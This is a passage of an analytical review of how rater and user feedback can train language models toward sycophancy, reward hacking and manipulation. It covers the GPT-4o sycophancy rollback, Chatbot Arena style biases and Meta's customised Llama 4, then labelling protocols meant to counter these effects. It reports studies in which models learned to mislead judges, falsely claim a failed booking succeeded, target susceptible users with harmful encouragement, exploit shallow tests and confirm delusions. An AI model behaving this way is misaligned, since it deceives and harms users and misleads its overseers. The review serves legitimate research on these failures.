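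The critique has no human study, which is its largest gap. The retrained model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody tested whether people found those wrong answers more convincing than before. This matters because a model can become more accurate overall and also more misleading when it is wrong. The rerun also covered only the reading task with paired votes, not the version with single judgments or the programming task.

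### Was the missing information a fault?

The original researchers replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because people with little time cannot check a long text either and judges in some earlier experiments had not seen the full text. They also pointed out that they had neither told the models to deceive nor deliberately rewarded deception. They said that shortening texts is common in training software, and that developers with less computing power than the leading companies may have to do it.

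This reply is a reasonable defence of the reward model, because hurried raters do approve answers they haven't checked. But Chandna and colleagues note that the judges in the earlier experiments had other ways to assess an argument. The reply is weaker for the model in training, because a developer who wants an assistant to answer questions about a document has no reason to hide nine-tenths of it. The paper had also presented its set-up as standard practice, not as a simulation of poor supervision.

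The measurements of human judgment remain valid despite the critique. Even though evaluators could consult the full text, they accepted many more wrong answers after training. But the explanation has changed. In terms of the reward-gap theory, the reward model could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could select for little besides persuasiveness.

This can happen outside a faulty experiment. No rater in the restaurant example can see the restaurant's accounts, so a reward model trained on their choices can't learn whether the 30% return is realistic. But ordinary training also includes many questions where raters can recognise a correct answer, and the reading results don't show how much a model would learn to mislead from that mixture. Chandna and colleagues think that the risk is plausible but that the reported effects are probably much too large.

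The criticism applies less to the programming result, because the model usually saw the whole problem and could earn the reward by writing a correct program. But that reward came from two easy tests, so the result is good evidence that a model can exploit a shallow check and only indirect evidence about human preferences.

### Stronger models and other stages of training

No published study appears to have repeated the human experiment with a stronger model. The closest test, from Google DeepMind, uses maths problems, where the judge has all the information it needs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge read each problem and solution and decided eight times whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of "correct"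 verdicts.

In the maths experiment, accuracy rose from a little under 67% to a peak of about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. The judge also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Full information therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking if the judge is weaker than the model it is judging. But the early improvement also supports the critique, because the model gained reward by answering correctly before it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The corrected reading experiment might have shown the same rise and fall with more training. The maths experiment doesn't test the paired format or human susceptibility, because the judge assessed one solution at a time and no people took part.

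Invented evidence is still common in trained models. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested twelve versions of open models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate was 4.8% for models before assistant training and 56.7% for later versions. Asking for citations increased fabrication in the later versions but not in the original ones. A simple preference model that used only surface features of citations scored the later versions' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

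A rater who counts sources without opening them would make the same mistake. But Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because the models may have learned to follow instructions, including requests for sources they don't have. Fabrication also did not increase most where the study had predicted the strongest incentive to fabricate. Researchers would have to change the reward during training to settle the question.

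An older study, *More RLHF, More Trust?*, suggests why it matters which stage of training causes a decline. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four small models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons and tested them on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy fell by an average of 25%, mostly before any preference training, when the models learned to imitate the chosen answers.

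Raters' choices could still have contributed, since they determined which answers the models imitated. But the researchers did not train models on the rejected answers for comparison, so they could not rule out that imitating any answers from that dataset would have done the same damage. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their first measurements after the imitation stage.

### Manipulation aimed at susceptible users

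Users can give a model more to exploit than hired evaluators can, because users' messages often reveal what they want to hear. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using language models to play the users. Micah Carroll, who co-led the study, later co-wrote the critique of the reading experiment.

The simulated users rated responses with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers took a Llama 3 model that had already been safety-trained and repeatedly trained it on these individual ratings with KTO, without paired comparisons. In one setting, users asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool failed and they didn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try a drug, and the model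 learned to leave out the risks. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to do something destructive.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the others appropriate advice. Reinforcement learning adjusts answers according to the prompt, so good feedback from 98% of users doesn't protect the rest if their messages reveal that they are susceptible. In the main experiment, the susceptible users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also targeted susceptible users when it had no such explicit descriptions.

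Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety data reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations only a little, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful helped more in some settings, but in the booking task it led to subtler manipulation. The model stopped falsely claiming success and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

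General tests also missed the problem. Scores on two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests often barely changed, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's. To find it, a developer would have had to examine conversations like those in training. The model's written reasoning was also a poor guide, because it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user.

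Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But the researchers had written the simulated users' instructions so that harmful answers would earn good ratings. The experiments show that models can learn through training to find and exploit users who reward harmful answers, but they don't measure how many real users do so. Williams and colleagues cited the reading and programming experiments as supporting evidence from real people, but the critique weakens that support.

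They also explain why hired raters should be harder to target. A model normally has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. The main exception is when raters hold the conversation themselves, as Anthropic's workers did for HH-RLHF.

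## User votes and ratings on deployed assistants

Developers also collect judgments from the people who use their assistants, who are the targets of any flattery in the answers. On Chatbot Arena, visitors choose between two answers, while users of ChatGPT and Claude can give an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down without seeing an alternative. If the paired format were the main reason people reward sycophancy, they should reward it much less when giving thumbs ratings.

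### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that began as a project at UC Berkeley. A visitor enters a prompt, two randomly selected models answer it anonymously, and the visitor picks the better answer, as the software developer Simon Willison explains in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025). According to the investment research site Contrary Research, the models' names appear only after the vote, and votes cast after that don't count. By May 2025, when it was called LMArena, the site had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models.

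The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with one score for each AI model instead of one for each answer. A model can therefore raise its score by giving better answers or by writing in a style that voters like. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tried to separate the two by adding style to the formula:

log-odds that model A wins = (*a* − *b*) + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + …

Here *a* and *b* are the models' scores, each *z* is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and each *γ* is the weight voters give that feature. The features were length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The scores now estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

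LMSYS divided each difference between two answers by the sum of their values, so 20 extra tokens count for more when the answers are short. The result is −0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and −0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then put the features on a common scale.

In LMSYS's formula, length had a weight of 0.249, and no other feature had a weight above 0.031. If the features were scaled by standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would beat an equally good answer 56% of the time. The strongest features in the 2023 study of Anthropic's comparisons had about the same effect. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so part of the higher weight reflected length.

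Small effects on single votes moved some models a long way, as the table of overall ranks shows.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Five models had tied for sixth place, so a slight change in score could separate them. The top model, a version of ChatGPT, stayed first under every control.

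LMSYS warns that this analysis is observational. An answer that works through the steps of a reasoning question will be longer and more likely to be right, so style control may remove credit it deserves. The effects of style also vary with the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 the site stopped using style control by default for models that search the web, because style affected votes on those models differently.

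Some votes depend on things outside the answers. In 2026 Arena turned a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons partway through, and found that voters favoured the answer on the left. Models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies also had an advantage. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias. It had already begun removing votes from users whose choices looked arbitrary.

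All these corrections change only the ranking, so a developer who trains a reward model on the raw votes will still teach it to score longer responses higher.

### Cheerful answers and corrected premises

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbots' answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive answers did so 59% of the time.

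These win rates probably exaggerate the effect of tone. LMArena had noticed that recent models were more expressive than older ones, and recent models also tend to be better, so the cheerful answer may often have come from the stronger model. In the regression, which adjusts for each model's overall strength, the weights on tone ran from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis made almost no difference.

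Voters sometimes preferred a harsher tone. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena attributes to prompts such as "Roast me" that ask for a harsh answer.

Tone is also hard to separate from substance. In LMArena's example of a very negative answer, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. The reply is blunt but correct, and a classifier that treats such corrections as negative will confuse disagreement with rudeness.

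LMArena told the classifier to ignore the user's messages, so sentiment control can't detect whether a friendly answer agreed with something false. This gap is serious because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena voters preferred agreement most strongly when a user's moral claim was invalid. Neither control would lower a model's rating for using two plain sentences to tell users they were right.

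### The customised version of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that one of them, Maverick, quickly took second place on the site. In its announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), Meta credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version it released for download.

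Three days later, in a statement also quoted by Willison, LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of its policy was not what it expected from developers. The site released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and promised to change its rules. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

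The answers in the released comparisons were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog complained that the winning answers were obnoxious and that most seemed to open by praising the user. Nobody appears to have measured how much the praise contributed to their wins.

The standard version of Meta's Maverick ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when LMArena added it. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a social media post that puts the model in 32nd place.

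Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, moved the customised model only from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder. If length and formatting explained the whole difference between the versions, the customised model should have dropped close to the standard one. Voters must have liked something the control did not measure, which could have been praise, a livelier tone or better conversation. Meta said it had tuned the model for conversation, which could include all three.

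The episode shows that a developer can gain many places in a ranking by optimising a model for voters. It is weaker evidence that voters rewarded manipulation, because a model that people enjoy talking to more is better in at least one respect.

Arena's rules, as of April 2026, require developers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they will release. But developers may test several variants anonymously, receive the results and some of the conversations from Arena, and then release whichever variant voters liked best. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models, and it favours the same surface cues even if no model is trained on the votes.

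### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which produced answers that were supportive but disingenuous. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, appeared on 2 May 2025 and describes the training in more detail.

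OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

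A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose that agreeing with a user's false belief lowers an answer's main reward by 0.5 and raises its thumbs reward by 1. With 80% of the weight on the main reward and 20% on thumbs, the reward gap is

0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.2

so training discourages agreement. With 60% and 40%, the gap is +0.1. For a model that originally agreed 30% of the time, the earlier formula gives an agreement rate of 14% after training at strength 5 with the first weights, and 41% with the second. Neither signal has changed, and a developer who checked each one separately would see nothing new.

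OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes a test that separated the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. The ratings were plausibly a cause, especially since models trained on simulated users' ratings learned to mislead in experiments by Williams and colleagues, but how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

OpenAI also did not describe the data behind the main reward signal. If that signal came partly from hired raters' paired choices, as in InstructGPT, then paired data were helping to restrain sycophancy while single ratings encouraged it, which is the opposite of what critics of the paired format expect.

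### Favourable tests and doubtful testers

OpenAI's checks before release mostly supported the update. The model did well on standard tests, though none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

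The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence, user ratings. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. If users reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings will do well when other users rate it. The company did not publish separate results for each measure, so we can't tell whether users who saw two answers were less impressed than users who saw one.

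OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the new model. By Sunday 27 April, it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then changed its release process. It said it would

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good
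- add sycophancy tests to its release checks
- give more weight to testers' impressions
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release

OpenAI also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. Its Model Spec, the published guide to how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the update went out, so the main failure was in measurement.

OpenAI reported less sycophancy in GPT-5 when it released the model in August 2025. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the version that reasons before answering in its *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*. Its *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists drops in sycophancy of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in early tests.

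These large reductions suggest that developers who measure sycophancy can reduce it. But the company tested its own models, and a lower score doesn't show whether the remaining cases are easier or harder for users to notice.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on conversations with people in distress. An update on 3 October led to 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes some users' continuing complaints about flattery, though its reporter's five informal tests did not support them.

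### Thumbs ratings in Claude conversations

OpenAI's accounts contain no figures on how users rated the flattering answers. Anthropic's data come closer to providing them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma led both this research and the 2023 study of sycophancy.

The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, lead the user to adopt the AI's value judgments, or put the AI in charge of personal decisions. They used two Claude models instead of reading the conversations themselves. One filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and the other rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of harm.

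About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In these cases, Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied invented information. It gave replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain" to some users who thought that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. At 100 million conversations a day, the same rate would produce about 76,000 such conversations.

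Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude could distort reality, and outright invention was rare. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

The figures are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so many moderate cases could have been rated severe, or the reverse. "Potential" also means that a conversation could affect someone, whether or not it did. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief, such as acting on it.

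The researchers studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations flagged for moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of positive ratings than rated conversations overall. This was true for all three kinds of harm and consistent across subjects, so the difference isn't just a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

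Among users who showed signs of actual harm, those who had adopted a false belief rated their conversations more favourably than average. Those who had acted on Claude's advice or accepted its value judgments against their own values gave much lower ratings than average, and many had expressed regret. In one recurring case, a user sent a message Claude had written and then felt that "it wasn't me".

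This fits the definition of manipulation used here, in which the person doesn't recognise the influence. People who recognised the harm rated the conversation down, while people who still believed the false claim had no reason to. Thumbs ratings can therefore penalise influence when users notice it and reward it when they don't. But the researchers found some of these cases by looking for regret, which partly explains the low ratings in that group.

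The ratings also don't show that users liked the harmful part. Sharma and colleagues treated each rating as applying to the whole conversation, and they could not know how the same user would have rated a different answer. A user may have appreciated forty helpful replies and hardly noticed the one that confirmed a suspicion.

### A reward model with no clear preference

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether an Anthropic reward model had the same tendency as the company's users. The model was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

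The researchers had a model write 3,600 conversations that invited a harmful reply, for example by asking Claude to confirm a claim or decide what the user should do. They kept the 360 that most often led to a harmful reply. For each conversation, they generated 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, had Claude Opus 4.5 judge which were disempowering, and used best-of-N to select the answers the reward model preferred.

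Having the reward model choose from more answers neither clearly reduced the share of disempowering answers nor raised it much. This is better than the thumbs ratings would suggest, since a reward model that simply copied users' approval should have raised the share. But it is disappointing for a reward model meant to favour honesty and harmlessness. Better answers were often available among the 32 candidates, and the reward model did not reliably pick them.

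A flat average can also hide opposite effects on different prompts. The judge was noisy too, sometimes classifying two answers with the same advice differently because only one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Even if such phrases don't affect a reward model's scores, the advice itself may.

The prompts were also artificial, and the researchers did not train a new model. The test shows that this reward model would probably not correct the problem by itself, but it does not show that Anthropic's training made the problem worse.

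### Comparing pairs with single ratings

| | Chatbot Arena | ChatGPT's added reward | Claude.ai ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user judges | Two anonymous answers | One answer | A conversation |
| What the feedback appeared to favour | Length, and to a lesser extent a positive tone | Agreement, in OpenAI's view | Conversations that could distort beliefs or judgment |
| What happened under optimisation | A customised model rose to second place | A more sycophantic model reached users | The reward model tested showed no clear preference |

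Claude's users, like most participants in the controlled experiments on personal advice, gave their ratings without choosing between two answers, so approval of validating answers doesn't depend on pairing. Pairing doesn't prevent it either, since Arena voters still leaned towards agreement even though a second answer can expose a flaw in the first.

The three systems differ in their users, models and questions, and researchers measured different cues in each, so comparing them can't show which format favours sycophancy more.

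A thumbs rating has a further problem, because most people never leave one. Suppose that 80% of users are satisfied with both validating and balanced advice about relationships. After balanced advice, 1% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. The share of positive ratings is then

(0.8 × 1%) / (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 2%) = 67%

If validation makes satisfied users grateful enough that 2% of them leave a rating, the share of positive ratings rises to 80%. Validating advice then looks 13 points better, although users are no more satisfied with it. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to score validation higher because more of the satisfied users left ratings.

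Trends in feedback are also hard to interpret because users choose which conversations to rate. Flagged conversations became more common in Claude's feedback during 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude or the people rating it had changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users complain about such mistakes, and personal conversations may make up more of the remaining feedback. Users who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to rate it poorly.

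Arena has a different selection problem. Its voters enjoy comparing models, and Willison describes them as enthusiasts. They may ask more test questions and fewer questions about their own lives than ordinary users do. Since June 2026, Arena has ranked AI agents partly by what users do, such as downloading a file the agent made or asking it to try again. These signals reduce the selection problem because they don't require anyone to stop and vote. But a user may also download the file because a bad answer persuaded them.

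## Labelling protocols that change the question put to raters

Answers that validate the user do well in thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings as well as in paired choices, so changing only the format of the judgment is unlikely to solve the problem. Several proposals also change what the rater has to decide, or add checks that show how much tone affected the decision.

### Scores, ties and strength of preference

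Absolute scoring, in which raters score each answer separately, would remove any extra weight that a comparison gives to tone. The best evidence for this comes from model judges, which were less swayed by an assertive rewrite when they scored this way. But raters would lose the second answer, which might have drawn their attention to a missing warning, and they would have to keep a steady standard across answers.

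People find it hard to score similar items consistently. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the median rater gave scores at least 15 points apart, out of 100, on more than half of the similar items they had rated. In another dataset, a rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Averaging over many raters partly removes this inconsistency, but it doesn't remove a liking for warmth that most raters share.

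A tie option addresses a different problem. Without one, raters who see no real difference still have to pick a winner. The option does little, however, unless training uses the ties. Suppose raters see 100 pairs of equally accurate answers, call 40 of them ties, and choose the warmer answer in 42 and the plainer one in 18. If the developer discards the ties, the warmer answer wins 70% of the remaining pairs. If each tie counts as half a win for both answers, the figure is 62%, and the log-odds in favour of warmth fall from 0.85 to 0.49.

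A preference-strength scale lets raters mark a choice as slight, so that the developer can give it less weight. But a rater who has been charmed may report a strong preference. *DARC* (2026) describes a fairly complete protocol of this kind, with scores from 0 to 10, paired choices with optional ties, answers in random order, and a written guide that stays on the screen. Its purpose was to evaluate answers, so it doesn't show which of these features reduces the influence of tone. The features add only a few seconds to each judgment.

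### Separate questions for accuracy, tone and the user's interests

A single question about which answer is better leaves each rater to decide what "better" means. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), many protocols leave the criteria open on purpose, especially with expert raters, because the reward model is supposed to learn them from raters' choices. Asking about each quality separately would at least record when a rater thought one answer was friendlier and the other more accurate.

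Raters can compare answers on separate qualities before choosing one overall. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six people compared answers to coding requests on seven qualities, including clarity and tone, then gave an overall preference and said how confident they were. But the researchers told them not to judge correctness, so the study can't show whether people judge accuracy separately from tone.

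In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators read 48 conversations and judged separately whether the user had given a cue, whether the answer had shifted to match it, and whether the shift had made the answer worse. On average, pairs of annotators agreed on 81% to 88% of these judgments. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement ranged from 0.46 for the user's cue to 0.72 for the harm to the answer. Two of the three annotators were among the paper's authors, and raters less familiar with the distinctions would probably agree less.

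Raters can also base their answers to separate questions on the same overall impression. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers, even though other people rated the tone. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), human raters treated refusing a request and not flattering the user as almost the same thing, while four model judges distinguished between them. This evidence is weak because the five human raters were the author, three relatives and one other person.

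Giving the accuracy question to different people doesn't remove the influence of tone, because they still read the confident or friendly text. It might be better to show them only a list of the answer's claims in neutral wording, such as "the investment will return 30% a year", so that they judge each claim without the congratulations around it. But whoever writes the list can change a claim by accident, and the list hides how certain the answer sounded, which can itself mislead.

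The question about the user's interests is harder still, since a hired rater doesn't know how much the user can afford to lose. It works better as a question about the response, such as whether it tells the user what to find out before investing. Answering all these questions takes a rater several times as long as making one choice.

### Rubrics written before anyone sees an answer

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer. If someone writes it before seeing any answers, a charming answer can't influence which criteria they choose. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. A language model writes a weighted rubric from the prompt alone, and another model later marks each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0). A rubric for the restaurant question might look like this:

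| Criterion | Weight | Warm answer | Questioning answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks where the 30% figure comes from | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Warns that the restaurant may pay nothing for years | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests working out an affordable loss | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Recognises the wish to help a friend | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives a clear opinion | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The weighted averages are 0.2 for the warm answer and 0.85 for the questioning one. Weng and colleagues then add an overall score, because a list of separate criteria can miss how well an answer works as a whole. When the prompt has no rules that a program can check, the reward is

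(rubric score + *α* × overall score) / (1 + *α*)

where *α* is the weight on the overall score. This lets tone back in. If the judge is charmed and gives the warm answer 0.9 overall and the questioning answer 0.7, then with *α* = 1 the rewards are 0.55 and 0.775. The questioning answer still wins, but its lead has shrunk from 0.65 to 0.225. During reinforcement learning, Weng and colleagues gradually reduced *α*.

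They tested the method on *RM-Bench* (2024), which has right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. On the hardest comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the method raised one judge's accuracy from 74.3% to 82.1% and a stronger judge's from 85.1% to 87.1%. This is good evidence that the combined method makes a model less likely to be misled by length and formatting. The test didn't cover praise or agreement, and no human raters used the rubrics.

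Rubrics can also make a reward model easier to correct. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) proposes a reward with a separate weight for each criterion, so that a developer can see and change how much each criterion contributes. The developer could also fix the sign of each weight in advance, so that the labels determine how much accuracy counts but can't make the model reward inaccuracy. A bias that the rubric doesn't mention is harder for such a model to learn, but a mistake in the rubric will affect every answer it scores.

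### Model raters that follow written principles

A developer can also give written principles to a model and use its choices in place of human labels. Anthropic's Constitutional AI works partly this way. The model reads a prompt, two answers and a principle, such as preferring the more honest answer, and then picks an answer. The model doesn't tire as human raters do, and outsiders can read the principles if the developer publishes them. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports feedback from explicit rules or models, because such feedback need not inherit human raters' biases.

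Models used as raters often favour agreeable answers too, since they have usually learned from human preferences. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, general-purpose judge models preferred the more agreeable version of an answer far more often than people did.

The principles can also reward agreement without anyone intending it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They had Claude Opus write a rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

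The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each rubric, and another copy with a rubric for the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the attractive values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the opposite values and 37.9% for a judge with no particular value. The gap between the two groups grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3 points at the end. For supportiveness, the gap was 6 points.

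These effects are modest, and they come from values picked to produce them in one model with 3 billion parameters. With 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions, so written principles are not biased towards agreement in general. A developer should still check how a judge applies each one, particularly when a kind answer and a correct answer differ.

### Repeated and reversed pairs

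Some labels would come out differently if the rater saw the pair again. To find them, a developer can show some pairs twice. Liu and colleagues model a rater who pays attention to a share *η* of pairs and flips a coin on the rest. Even an attentive rater is sometimes unsure and has to guess, with probability *δ*. The chance that two labels for the same pair match is then

1/2 + *η*(1 − *δ*)/2

If *δ* is 0.1, a rater who always pays attention should give matching labels on 95% of repeated pairs, and one who pays attention to 80% of pairs should match on 86%.

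The usual alternative is to have an expert check some of the labels. On three of the four datasets Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal expert check would need roughly 100 to 500 pairs per rater, because most of the answers were so close that careful people could disagree. Repeating pairs usually took fewer, and it doesn't require the developer to pay an expert.

The second showing should reverse the order of the answers, so that a rater who always picks the one on the left looks perfectly inconsistent rather than perfectly consistent. Enough time should also pass for the rater to forget the first choice.

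Showing a rater the same pair more than once can't detect a steady bias, because a rater who always picks the warmer answer will make the same choice each time. Comparing raters doesn't help either if they share the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes this point about strain from shared working conditions, which could push many raters in the same direction.

Deleting inconsistent labels can strengthen a bias. Suppose that half of 100 raters always pick the warmer of two equally accurate answers and the other half flip a coin. The warmer answer gets 75% of the choices. On a second showing, half of the coin-flippers repeat their first choice by chance. If the developer keeps only the consistent raters, 50 of the remaining 75 always pick the warmer answer and the other 25 split evenly, so the warmer answer gets 83%. Recording the inconsistent choices as ties would keep it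 at 75%.

Hidden questions with known answers can catch some of what repetition misses. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend a few dozen to a hundred per rater, with clear answers and the same format as ordinary pairs. In their test with 90 online raters, these questions separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than obvious checks like "Please select the first option".

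Liu, Cai and colleagues find check questions by looking for pairs where an existing reward model is most certain of the winner. This is risky for detecting a bias towards warmth. If the reward model already favours warm answers, some of the choices it is certain about may be wrong, and a rater who correctly resists the warm answer will fail the check. They suggest having experts filter the questions, which seems essential here.

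### Control pairs that differ only in tone

In a control pair, two responses make the same points in different tones, so a consistent preference for one shows how much tone affects raters' choices. The researcher should rewrite both versions, and someone else should check that neither has gained or lost a claim.

Suppose raters judge 100 control pairs and pick the warmer answer in 70. The log-odds tilt towards warmth is

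log(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

If raters had no preference, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. With 100 independent judgments, the true tilt probably lies between about 0.4 and 1.3.

The tilt toward warmth matters when the less accurate answer is the warmer one. An accurate answer that would win 60% of the time at equal tone has log-odds of 0.41. Against a warmer answer, the tilt subtracts 0.85, which leaves −0.44, so the accurate answer wins only 39% of the time. To break even, it would have to win 70% of the time at equal tone.

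Training would enlarge the preference. If a model used the warm version 30% of the time before training, the reweighting formula gives 50% afterwards at strength 1 and 97% at strength 5.

None of the 70 choices is a mistake, because a rater who finds two answers equally accurate can reasonably prefer the kinder one. The developer should keep them and use the measured preference for warmth to correct other labels, by including warmth as a separate term when fitting the reward model. Arena does this for length, but its method doesn't measure how often longer answers win because they are better. Control pairs avoid that problem by holding the content constant. They require rewriting, checking and about 100 extra judgments for each cue.

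### Asking only what is wrong

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Quan Cheng (2026) argues that developers should ask what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. What counts as better depends on the person, the situation and many qualities that trade off against each other, and a single choice records little of this. It does still record agreement with the user, because agreement tends to go with answers that seem good. Cheng holds that errors are separate and checkable, and that each prohibition permanently rules out some bad answers. With enough prohibitions, the remaining answers should be acceptable.

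A rater using this protocol might mark the warm answer for accepting the 30% return without evidence and leaving out the risk of loss. The rater wouldn't have to decide whether the answer's friendliness made up for these faults.

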